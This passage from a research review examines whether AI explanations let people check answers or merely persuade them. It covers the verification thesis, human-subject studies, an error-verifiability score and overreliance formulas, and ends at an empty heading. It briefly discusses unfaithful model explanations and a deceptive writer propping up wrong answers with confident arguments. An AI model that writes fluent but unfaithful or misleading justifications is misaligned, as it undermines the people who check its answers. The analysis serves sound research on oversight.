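An explanation can be faithful or checkable without being both. Suppose a language model says that 8,633 is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633. If the model had seen the number in a list of non-primes and produced the factors only afterwards, the explanation is unfaithful, but the reader can still multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the answer. Fok and Weld point out that people similarly reach conclusions by intuition and then work out justifications for them. Such a justification doesn't describe how the person reached the conclusion, but it may give others a good way to check it.

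For the opposite case, Fok and Weld use a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A list of all the weights is completely faithful to the model, but no one could use thousands of numbers to verify a prediction. Even a reader who redid the sum would learn only that the model had added correctly, not whether a patient was ill or a borrower would default.

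This matters for language models because their explanations are often unfaithful. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that the text a model produces when asked to explain its output does not accurately reflect the process behind that output, and so should not be called an explanation. Such text does count as an explanation under the broader definition used here, and readers can check it if it contains something like the factors of 8,633.

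Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary for most purposes, except when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can do. But in an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people who saw fully correct explanations still varied widely in how well they could predict the AI's decisions, perhaps partly because some looked only at the heatmap and ignored the data underneath.

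### What the checker has to know

Psychologists faced a similar question when they studied how groups solve problems. If one member finds the right answer, will the others adopt it? Laughlin and Ellis (1986) found that it depends on whether that member can demonstrate the answer. According to Fok and Weld, who trace the idea to an earlier paper by Laughlin and Adamopoulos, an answer is demonstrable under four conditions:

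1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics in which to state the problem.
2. The available information is sufficient for a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Mathematical problems and puzzles such as Sudoku can meet all four conditions, and on such tasks a group needed only one member with the right answer. On tasks that call for a judgement of taste or value, a group can agree on an answer but cannot prove it correct. Fok and Weld place loan applications and predictions of reoffending in this category. These fit slightly oddly, because they do eventually have a correct answer, but they fail the second condition because the information that would settle them does not exist when the decision is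 made.

The traveller with the train ticket can check the assistant's answer only if they both mean the same thing by "refundable", the fare conditions cover this ticket, the assistant shows the relevant line, and the traveller understands it. If the line reads "refundable less administration charge prior to validation", someone who doesn't know whether their ticket has been validated can't use it to check the answer.

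The third condition means that only some readers can check a given explanation. Fok and Weld note that a drawn path can help only a person who knows what counts as a legal path. Similarly, a medical image with a suspicious area marked may help a doctor who knows where the prostate lies and that dark tissue can indicate a tumour, but not the patient. Recognising a solution usually takes less knowledge than finding one, though how much less varies by task. This is why verification can be useful to non-experts.

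The studies of groups examine what happens when a member with the right answer tries to convince the others. An AI also gives explanations for its wrong answers, so its user must also be able to recognise when a demonstration fails. Group members can also question each other, but most of the AI explanations that researchers have tested are fixed texts or pictures that the reader can't question.

### Is the thesis more than a tautology?

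Fok and Weld admit that their theory may look self-evident. An explanation is useful for a decision if it helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and it allows verification if it helps them find out which answers are right. These definitions are so similar that the first premise is nearly circular. The other two premises could turn out to be false, and so could the view that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. To test the first premise, researchers would need to measure how well an explanation allows verification before they see whether it improved anyone's decisions.

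Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer one possible measure. They imagine an ideal decision maker who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome, updates their beliefs accordingly and always chooses the best action. Let R(V) be the average payoff this person achieves after seeing information V, and R(∅) the payoff when they know only the overall frequencies. The value of an explanation Z by itself is then

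R(Z) − R(∅)

Guo and colleagues applied this to a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy that found disease scored 1, an unnecessary one 0, and no biopsy 0.5. Decisions based on all the information about the patient scored about 0.12 higher than decisions based on the overall frequencies alone. Similar cases alone captured substantially less of this gain, and feature weights from LIME and SHAP alone captured even less. This supports the second premise for one medical task, because even the best of these explanations left most of the work of deciding to the doctor.

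The measure does not quite capture checkability, however. A quoted fare condition can answer the traveller's question by itself, but a maze path is worthless without the walls around it, so R(Z) would underrate it. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for their ideal decision maker if it was computed from the case and the AI's answer and the decision maker already has both:

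R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

Here X is the information about the case and Ŷ is the AI's answer. A path drawn through a maze helps people because it saves them work, though someone who could take in the whole maze at once wouldn't need it. Explanations can help by reducing the effort of using information that people already have or by supplying facts that they lack. The formula ignores effort, so it can't distinguish a drawn path from the written directions, which people found much harder to follow.

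### The survey of earlier studies

Fok and Weld's main evidence is a 29-row table of earlier experiments. For each row, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the human-AI pair achieved complementary performance.

| Explanation enabled verification? | Complementary performance? | Rows | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Mostly predictions such as income, reoffending or prices |
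| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 | Review sentiment, logic questions, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, two sets of multiple-choice questions |
| Yes | No | 0 | None |

The split is perfect, but it would be more convincing if someone who did not know the results had judged the explanations. Fok and Weld made the judgements themselves, and they do not describe how they did so or how they selected the studies. Two rows show how much discretion they had. Both concern rationales for multiple-choice questions on long texts. The table lists one as not enabling verification and the other, where people could interact with the AI, as enabling it. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a reader can't tell whether Fok and Weld would have given the same verdicts if the results had been reversed.

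The rows also differ in ways other than verification. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature importance, mostly for predictions about people, while four of the five successes involved answering questions. Question answering may suit cooperation between people and AI better, or interaction may have helped in the two studies that allowed it. The maze experiments are stronger evidence about the effect of verification because they kept the task the same and changed only the explanation, though their analysis of joint accuracy was exploratory.

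Based on the table, feature importance has a poor record in decisions about individual cases, and the known successes come from tasks where people could plausibly check the answer. This evidence can't establish that explanations help only by letting people verify answers.

### Explanations that expose errors

An explanation may hint that the AI is wrong without settling whether it is. In an invented example, the AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its explanation looks flawed in 10 of the 20 wrong cases and 8 of the 80 right ones. A person who rejects the answer whenever the explanation looks flawed will be right 82 times, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 10 wrong ones. If the person would have scored less than 82 alone, the pair has achieved complementary performance, even though none of the explanations settled whether an answer was right.

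The gain is small because 8 of the 18 rejected answers were right, and rejecting a right answer is the second of Fok and Weld's failure cases. But the gain shows that an explanation can help without allowing verification in the strict sense. Fok and Weld accept that some explanations have helped by revealing model errors when those errors were glaring enough, and they cite two examples.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud as they worked with an AI. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's answer. Eight of the cases came with feature weights or highlighted words. The other eight came with the two most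 similar training cases, along with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| | Person alone | AI alone | With feature weights or highlights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Showing participants similar cases produced complementary performance on both tasks. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been correct only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions, so participants must have done more than copy. Feature weights and highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, as in earlier studies. Several participants said that highlights led them to skim the biography or think less.

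Participants' comments suggest that similar cases worked because, when the AI had been wrong about both of them, people usually took this as a warning and looked for reasons to overrule it. The AI was wrong in 78 of the decisions made with similar cases. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people got 20 right. In the 33 where it had been right about both, people got only 9 right.

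In the 130 decisions where the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases, so in this sample two wrong predictions always meant that the present answer was wrong too. This warning would presumably be less reliable on a larger set of cases. Chen and colleagues had also deliberately included more errors than the AI normally makes, which gave the warning more chances to be useful. Two correct predictions, however, did not show that the present answer was right.

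The study was small and its statistics were exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so they may have been better than most people at interpreting a model's past mistakes. No one saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the similar cases and how much from the advice itself. The study is also missing from Fok and Weld's table, where it would have fit poorly because it found complementary performance with an explanation that does not settle the answer.

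In the other study, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked people whether an AI had labelled an image correctly. Some saw only the label and a confidence score. Others also saw up to five similar images with the same label, and in some groups coloured boxes linked matching parts of the images, such as the beaks of two birds. About 60 people used each version, and the AI was wrong on half of the images. The table below gives the results for birds, with some rates calculated from the reported accuracies.

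| Shown with the AI's label | Accepted right labels | Accepted wrong labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 90% | 59% | 31 points |
| Similar images | 96% | 67% | 29 points |
| Similar images with matching parts marked | 86% | 47% | 39 points |

Similar images alone made people more willing to accept any label, as a persuasive explanation does. Marking the matching parts with boxes made people more sceptical of all labels, but especially of wrong ones, so they got better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7% when people saw the same kind of explanation with the boxes hidden. The boxes probably helped by directing people to details worth comparing, which makes a label easier to check but doesn't prove it right.

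The benefit did not extend to photographs of everyday objects and animals. People who saw no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for the groups that saw one. The groups saw different images and different AI errors, so the comparison is not exact, but the result fits the maze finding that explanations help little when people can easily do the task alone.

The complementary performance that Nguyen and colleagues report came mainly from a different arrangement, in which the AI classified the images it was confident about and people judged only the rest. On everyday images, the AI alone was 86.1% accurate. The pair reached 88.6% without any explanation, about the same as with the best explanation. On birds, the pair using marked parts reached 86.3%, 0.8 points above its AI alone, but an ordinary image classifier scored 87.4% with no human help.

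Both studies count against the claim that an explanation can help only if it settles whether an answer is right. They fit the weaker claim that an explanation helps more the more it reduces the effort of telling right answers from wrong ones, with a certificate as the extreme case. Even a certificate does not guarantee a good final decision. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two imaginary users who check answers equally well but differ in how well they solve the remaining cases.

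## Telling a checkable explanation from a persuasive one

An explanation that people cannot check may still persuade them. If the traveller's assistant adds two confident sentences to its answer, the traveller may become more likely to cancel the trip whether or not the ticket is refundable. A checkable explanation should instead lead people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The two kinds of explanation can look alike, so researchers have to observe how people respond to them.

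### Measuring the difference

Let r be the share of right AI answers that people accept, and w the share of wrong answers they accept. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers is then r − w. A checkable explanation increases this difference, while a purely persuasive one raises r and w by about the same amount.

Overall accuracy can hide this. If p is the chance that the AI is right, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

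accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

In the invented example below, the AI is right 80% of the time.

| Invented case | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 25 points | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 65% | 25 points | 79% |
| Checkable explanation | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% |
| Accepting every answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |

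The persuasive explanation raises accuracy almost as much as the checkable one because most of the AI's answers are right. The difference appears only when the researchers count the AI's right and wrong answers separately.

Researchers can also make half of the AI's answers wrong. Accuracy then equals 50% plus half of the discrimination, so the two measures always rank explanations in the same order. But people see far more errors than in ordinary use, which may make them unusually suspicious.

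Subtracting one rate from the other has a weakness too, because the difference tends to shrink when people accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability from their readiness to say yes, can correct for this. It assumes that each answer seems right to the reader to some degree, and that the reader accepts it if it seems right enough. A reader might accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a difference of 38 points. If the same reader became more lenient, the rates could rise to 93% and 69%, a difference of 24 points, with no change in ability. The theory's measure of ability, d′ ("d-prime"), would be 1 in both cases.

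### Traces, summaries and arguments

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of explanation that users of language models commonly see. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

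Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, and a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and both kinds of argument.

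| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference | Responses rating the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | n/a |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |

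Palod and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade without informing, and that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of answers correctly. The trace group also scored slightly higher on d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones (0.57 to 0.54). The researchers describe the two-sided group as the only one that both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group without an explanation, but the group that saw summaries did so too.

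The groups differed more in how readily they accepted answers. People with traces judged 64.5% of all answers to be right, compared with 57.3% of people with two-sided explanations. Which type of explanation is better depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, people with traces would judge about 72% of answers correctly and people with two-sided explanations about 66%. In a task where accepting a wrong answer does great harm, people with two-sided explanations might still do better because they accept fewer answers.

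The study is too small to rank the explanations with much confidence. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, half of them on the same two problems. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of accepting wrong answers is 37% to 57% with two-sided explanations and 44% to 63% with traces. In an analysis that allowed for differences between people and between problems, the one-sided group accepted significantly more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017), but the trace group did not (p = 0.139). Two-sided explanations also improved accuracy over the answer alone in that analysis (p = 0.032). In a simpler comparison, the improvement was 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so it could be due to chance.

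An example from Palod and colleagues suggests why two-sided explanations might make people cautious without helping them check. The model had evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but did not show that the model had made any of them. A writer could produce a similar list for almost any answer, right or wrong. To use the list, the reader would have to check the calculation for those mistakes.

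Participants' prior knowledge also seems to have mattered. Before seeing the AI's answer, they said whether they could solve the problem. Those who immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, and none of the explanations improved on that. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time were right 47% of the time with the answer alone and 64% with a two-sided explanation. Those who said they could not solve it were right 47% of the time with the answer alone, 57% with a two-sided explanation and 59% with a trace. These subgroups are small, but the first result resembles the maze experiments, where the drawn path was of little use to people who could easily find the exit themselves.

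### Why people's own ratings mislead

Participants' own ratings of helpfulness gave a different ranking. They rated one-sided explanations helpful most often and reasoning traces least often, although the group shown traces was at least as good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Within the trace group, participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% versus 67%). They seem to have used "helpful" to mean something close to "convincing". The wording of the question may have contributed, since participants were asked whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. They also rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted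 its conclusion.

Similarly, a rise in people's stated trust is welcome if the AI deserves it, but the rating alone cannot show whether it does. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by its internal probabilities. Their calibration gap is the difference between the two. Their discrimination gap is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than people's confidence does.

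Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. This would count as persuasion under the test, because length alone gives a reader no reason to believe an answer more strongly. Steyvers and colleagues then adjusted the wording of the explanations to better reflect the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed, which means people became better at telling which answers were likely to be right.

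Wording that conveys doubt can therefore be informative without making an answer checkable. If the assistant says it is fairly unsure whether the ticket is refundable, the traveller learns that the answer deserves a closer look. In the earlier inequality, the traveller has a better estimate of p, the chance that the AI is right, but checking the fare conditions takes as much effort as before.

A deceptive writer could exploit the same cues by supporting a wrong answer with a long, confident argument. Bansal's experiment with law school admission questions came close to testing this, and its carefully matched arguments for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Such arguments can even make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, if they raise acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones.

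### Explained recommendations in a real competition

Most of these experiments used test questions, but a field study found a similar pattern among people reviewing real proposals. MIT Solve runs competitions for social ventures, including the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 other reviewers to decide whether each of 48 proposals to the challenge was good enough to advance.

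Reviewers worked without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with both a recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each reviewer to two of these three conditions. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, reviewers followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than recommendations without one. On objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

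This is probably because reviewers could check an objective claim against the proposal. The proposal can't settle a subjective question, so a fluent argument can influence the decision more. Mouse-tracking data fit this explanation. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, reviewers who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if the AI also gave a rationale. However, the clicking may not have caused the disagreement, because reviewers who already doubted the recommendation may have been looking for reasons to reject it.

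Following the AI more often would improve decisions if its recommendations were better than the reviewers' own judgements. A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. Reviewers who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, made better decisions than those without AI. Adding rationales made reviewers follow the AI more often but did not measurably improve their decisions.

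A newer version of the research appears less favourable to rationales. According to a trade-press article by Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, it found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Reviewers who had rationales were especially likely to follow the AI when it recommended rejection, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The two accounts differ on whether explained advice was better than no advice, but in both the rationale increased compliance without improving decisions. A "wrong" decision here means one that differed from the panel's, which is a looser standard than an exam's answer key.

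### A score for explanations

Experiments with people are slow and usually small, so they are a poor way to compare many models or styles of explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a score for a quality they call error verifiability. Language models can calculate this score by standing in for the human reader.

A rater first sees a question and the model's answer and judges whether the answer is right. A rater then judges the same answer with its justification, which is whatever reasoning or explanation the model shows the user. The first judgement serves as a measure of difficulty. If it is mistaken, the answer is hard to judge without help. Dividing right and wrong answers in this way gives four cells, and each cell's score is the share of judgements that are correct once the rater has seen the justification. The balanced score, v_bal,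 is the average of the four:

v_bal = ¼ × (hard wrong + easy wrong + hard right + easy right)

The table shows the calculation for two models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

| Cell | First judgement, without the justification | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard wrong | Rater accepted a wrong answer | 0.469 | 0.073 |
| Easy wrong | Rater rejected a wrong answer | 0.723 | 0.263 |
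| Hard right | Rater rejected a right answer | 0.886 | 0.950 |
| Easy right | Rater accepted a right answer | 0.962 | 0.991 |
| Balanced score | | 0.760 | 0.569 |

A rater who accepts everything scores 0 in both cells for wrong answers and 1 in both cells for right answers, which averages to 0.5. Rejecting everything also gives 0.5. A rater therefore can't get a high score just by trusting a model that is usually right. If the model is right 90% of the time, accepting every answer gives 90% accuracy but a balanced score of only 0.5.

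When hard and easy cases count equally, the score equals 0.5 plus half the discrimination, which is the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. OLMo2's score of 0.760 corresponds to a difference of 52 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V3's 0.569 to about 14.

Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters and averaged their scores. The raters could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning for the first judgement, but had to answer yes or no immediately for the second. The researchers chose this setup because it agreed best with human judgements, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Some of DeepSeek-V3's low score on easy wrong answers may be due to the raters answering without written reasoning, and not just to the persuasiveness of the model's justifications.

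A score above 0.5 also doesn't prove that the justification helped. If the second judgement came from an independent rater who never saw a justification but was right 80% of the time in every cell, the score would still be 0.8. The score is therefore most informative when used to compare different justifications for the same answers.

### The check with students

To see whether the raters behaved like people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a screening test. The study used 40 competition mathematics problems, ten from each cell. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. They had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator.

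The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it is weak evidence that the justifications did harm. But there is no sign that they helped, even though some must have contained the mistake that led to the wrong answer. The students could already judge most answers correctly without help, which left limited room for improvement.

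The raters' agreement with the students was moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 without justifications and 0.50 with them. Zhu and colleagues call this agreement high, which seems too strong. People judged only the mathematics questions, so the results on factual questions depend entirely on how language models react to explanations.

### More capable models and preference training

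The main comparison covered seven models on 200 questions sampled from each of five benchmarks, two testing mathematics and three testing factual knowledge. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, mostly because the raters did worse on those models' wrong answers. Better models make fewer errors, but if people react in the same way as the raters, the remaining errors are harder to catch.

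This pattern has exceptions. On the competition mathematics benchmark, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and also had the highest score, 0.833. The researchers class Qwen3 with the frontier models, but they used an eight-billion-parameter version, about the same size as the small models in the comparison.

The most accurate models also left very few errors to study. Qwen3 answered 98% of the competition problems correctly, so it made only about four mistakes on 200 questions, and those mistakes determined half of its balanced score. A model that gets easy questions right will make its mistakes on harder ones, where any justification might be difficult to judge. So the comparison between models can't separate how persuasive the writing is from how hard the questions are.

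Zhu and colleagues also followed two smaller models through training. After initial training on large amounts of text, developers had fine-tuned the models on example answers and then applied direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses to train a model towards the preferred one. For Tulu 3.1 8B on the word problems, the score for hard-to-spot wrong answers fell from 0.717 before preference training to 0.602 after it. The researchers suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which removes cues that would expose the wrong ones.

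That is plausible, but the evidence for the drop is not very strong. The finished version of the same model scores 0.656 on the same measure in one table, 0.506 in another and 0.424 in a third. These repeated measurements differ by more than the drop. On factual questions from the MMLU benchmark, the corresponding score rose slightly after preference training, from 0.286 to 0.299.

Both finished models had higher balanced scores than their untuned versions on all four benchmarks in this comparison, by 0.05 to 0.13, although the researchers describe error verifiability as stagnant during training. Most of the gain came from raters recognising right answers more often. On the word problems, for instance, Tulu's score for hard right answers rose from 0.633 to 0.897, while its scores for both kinds of wrong answer fell. Training seems to have made correct reasoning easier to recognise without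 making mistakes easier to find.

### Rewriting the justification

Fluent writing may hide errors, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether better writing could reveal them. They rewrote the justifications three small models gave for their answers, but kept the answers the same. Three of the rewrites changed only the style, by putting the reasoning into numbered steps, making it more formal or shortening it.

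Another method, reflect-and-rephrase, had a model compare the original solution with other attempts at the same question, identify where they differed and rewrite the justification to point out doubtful steps. For factual questions, the researchers also tried oracle-rephrase, in which one model extracted the individual claims from a justification and a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) checked whether each was correct. The rewritten justification carried a visible note beside any claim that was wrong or impossible to verify.

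| Rewrite | Change in balanced score, mathematics | Change in balanced score, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with alternative solutions | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Outside fact-checking | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changes in style gave no consistent gain, and on the word problems all three styles lowered every model's score. Comparison with alternative solutions helped all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by up to 0.083 (about 17 points of discrimination). Comparison did not reliably help on factual questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that inconsistent calculations reveal a mistake, whereas a false claim can be consistent with everything around it. Several attempts by the same model might also repeat the same false claim.

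The failure of restyling may not generalize to human readers. In maze tasks, a drawn path helped people more than written directions because it took less effort to follow, but a language model saves no such effort by reading a numbered list instead of a paragraph. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which interactive layouts helped people find errors in a model's reasoning.

Hedging didn't help much either. The researchers ranked each model's justifications by one of three measures of the model's confidence, then reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure. If those measures had identified the errors, the score should have peaked when only some justifications were hedged. In most cases it was highest when all or none were hedged, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence apparently did not indicate which answers were wrong.

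This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues, who improved people's judgements by matching the wording of explanations to the model's confidence. But hedging is only as informative as the confidence measure behind it, so it may work for one model and fail for another. Steyvers and colleagues also measured people's confidence, while the other study used language models as raters.

Choosing among several responses was no more reliable. Zhu and colleagues generated several answers to each question and tried nine ways of picking one, such as taking the shortest or the one the model was most confident in. None consistently improved the score. Picking by confidence raised one model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 4 points but lowered its balanced score by 0.05.

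Gains from fact-checking may not mean that raters checked the answer, because the score records only whether they reached the right verdict, not how. If a note beside the assistant's answer states that the ticket is not refundable, a traveller can reject the answer without looking at the fare conditions and get the same score as one who read the relevant clause. That traveller now relies on the fact-checker instead of the assistant, and may have no way to notice when the fact-checker is wrong. One way to find out whether readers check the notes or merely believe them would be to attach some false notes to correct answers, since readers who check would reject those notes.

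## When fewer accepted errors mean better joint decisions

Reducing overreliance improves joint accuracy only if people can replace the wrong answers they reject with correct ones and don't reject too many correct answers.

### Joint accuracy from five quantities

Five quantities determine how often the final answer is right:

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- c is the share of right AI answers that the person accepts (it no longer stands for the cost of checking).
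- o is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, which is the rate of overreliance.
- h₁ is how often the person ends up with the right answer after rejecting a right AI answer, for example by distrusting it, solving the problem alone and getting the same result.
- h₀ is how often the person finds the right answer after rejecting a wrong one.

The final answer is right if the person accepts a right AI answer, rejects one but gets there anyway, or rejects a wrong one and replaces it correctly. Adding up the chances gives

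joint accuracy = a[c + (1 − c)h₁] + (1 − a)(1 − o)h₀

In a yes-or-no task, h₁ is 0 and h₀ is 1, so the formula reduces to the one for judging answers as right or wrong. The invented cases below assume a task with more options, an AI that is right 80% of the time, and a person who is right 70% of the time after rejecting the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

| Invented case | Accepts right answers (c) | Accepts wrong answers (o) | Joint accuracy |
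|---|---|---|---|
| High overreliance | 95% | 60% | 84.4% |
| Low overreliance | 95% | 20% | 90.0% |
| Low overreliance, more right answers rejected | 80% | 20% | 86.4% |

Cutting overreliance from 60% to 20% adds 5.6 points to joint accuracy, but nearly two thirds of that gain disappears if the person also becomes more suspicious of right answers. Each one-point drop in overreliance (o) adds (1 − a)h₀, or 0.14 points, while each one-point drop in the acceptance of right answers (c) subtracts a(1 − h₁), or 0.24 points. To avoid lowering joint accuracy, an intervention must therefore reduce overreliance by at least 1.7 points for every point it takes off the acceptance of right answers. If the AI is right 98% of the time, it must reduce overreliance by 21 points for every such point.

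### Beating the AI alone

The pair does better than the AI alone when joint accuracy exceeds a, which simplifies to

(1 − a)(1 − o)h₀ > a(1 − c)(1 − h₁)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects an AI error. The right side is the share in which the person changes a correct AI answer to a wrong one. Solving for 1 − c gives the largest share of correct answers that the person can reject before the pair becomes less accurate than the AI alone. The table assumes that the person still accepts 20% of wrong answers.

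| AI accuracy | Most right answers the person may reject, if right 70% of the time after a rejection | Most right answers the person may reject, yes-or-no task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47% | 20% |
| 90% | 21% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 1.6% |

The person who raised an 80% accurate system to 90% by accepting 95% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones would lower a 98% accurate system to 97.65%. They would be just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the system would make so few errors that three out of four answers they rejected would be right.

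As AI systems become more accurate, the people checking them must raise fewer false alarms for the checking to help. An explanation that merely arouses suspicion, such as a list of possible mistakes, will soon do more harm than good. A certificate can still help, because it gives a careful person no reason to reject a right answer. The limit on false alarms may also be lower than the table implies, since the questions that a strong system gets wrong are often ones that people find hard too. If a person could replace only 30% of the 98% system's rejected errors with right answers, they could reject at most 1.6% of its right answers before checking lowered joint accuracy.

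The analysis so far counts every error equally. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) point out in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that a rare error in radiology or bail decisions can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth keeping a person involved even if the AI is more accurate on average. The formula can show how much more harmful the AI's errors would have to be to justify this. In the 98% example, the person corrects 1.12 AI errors per 100 cases and introduces 1.47 new ones. Their involvement therefore reduces total harm if the errors they correct are on average more than about 1.3 times as harmful as those they introduce.

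### Equal checking, unequal results

Fok and Weld illustrate the importance of h₀ with two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them see perfectly whether it is right. They accept every right answer and solve the remaining cases themselves:

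Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%
Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Both pairs achieve complementary performance. Blake gains 5 points from the AI and Avery gains 2, but Blake still finishes 27 points behind. The two pairs would look equally good in a study that reported only how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

Fok and Weld criticise outcome-graded reliance, their term for judging people by whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which judges the choice to rely on the AI by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. In their example, a person has been right 60% of the time on a task and the AI 99.999%. If the person is unsure and accepts the AI's answer, they have chosen well, even in the one case in 100,000 where the AI is wrong and outcome grading would count their choice as overreliance.

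Someone who knows only how accurate they and the AI are overall can do no better than always follow the more accurate one, which rules out complementary performance. Knowing something about the individual case can help. Experienced photographers, for example, override automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because they know it often fails there. People can also use the recommendation itself. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, they can accept its positive results and examine only the negative ones.

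Strategy is harder to measure than outcomes, because researchers have to estimate how well the person and the AI could each be expected to do on a given case. A sensible strategy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since people may misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

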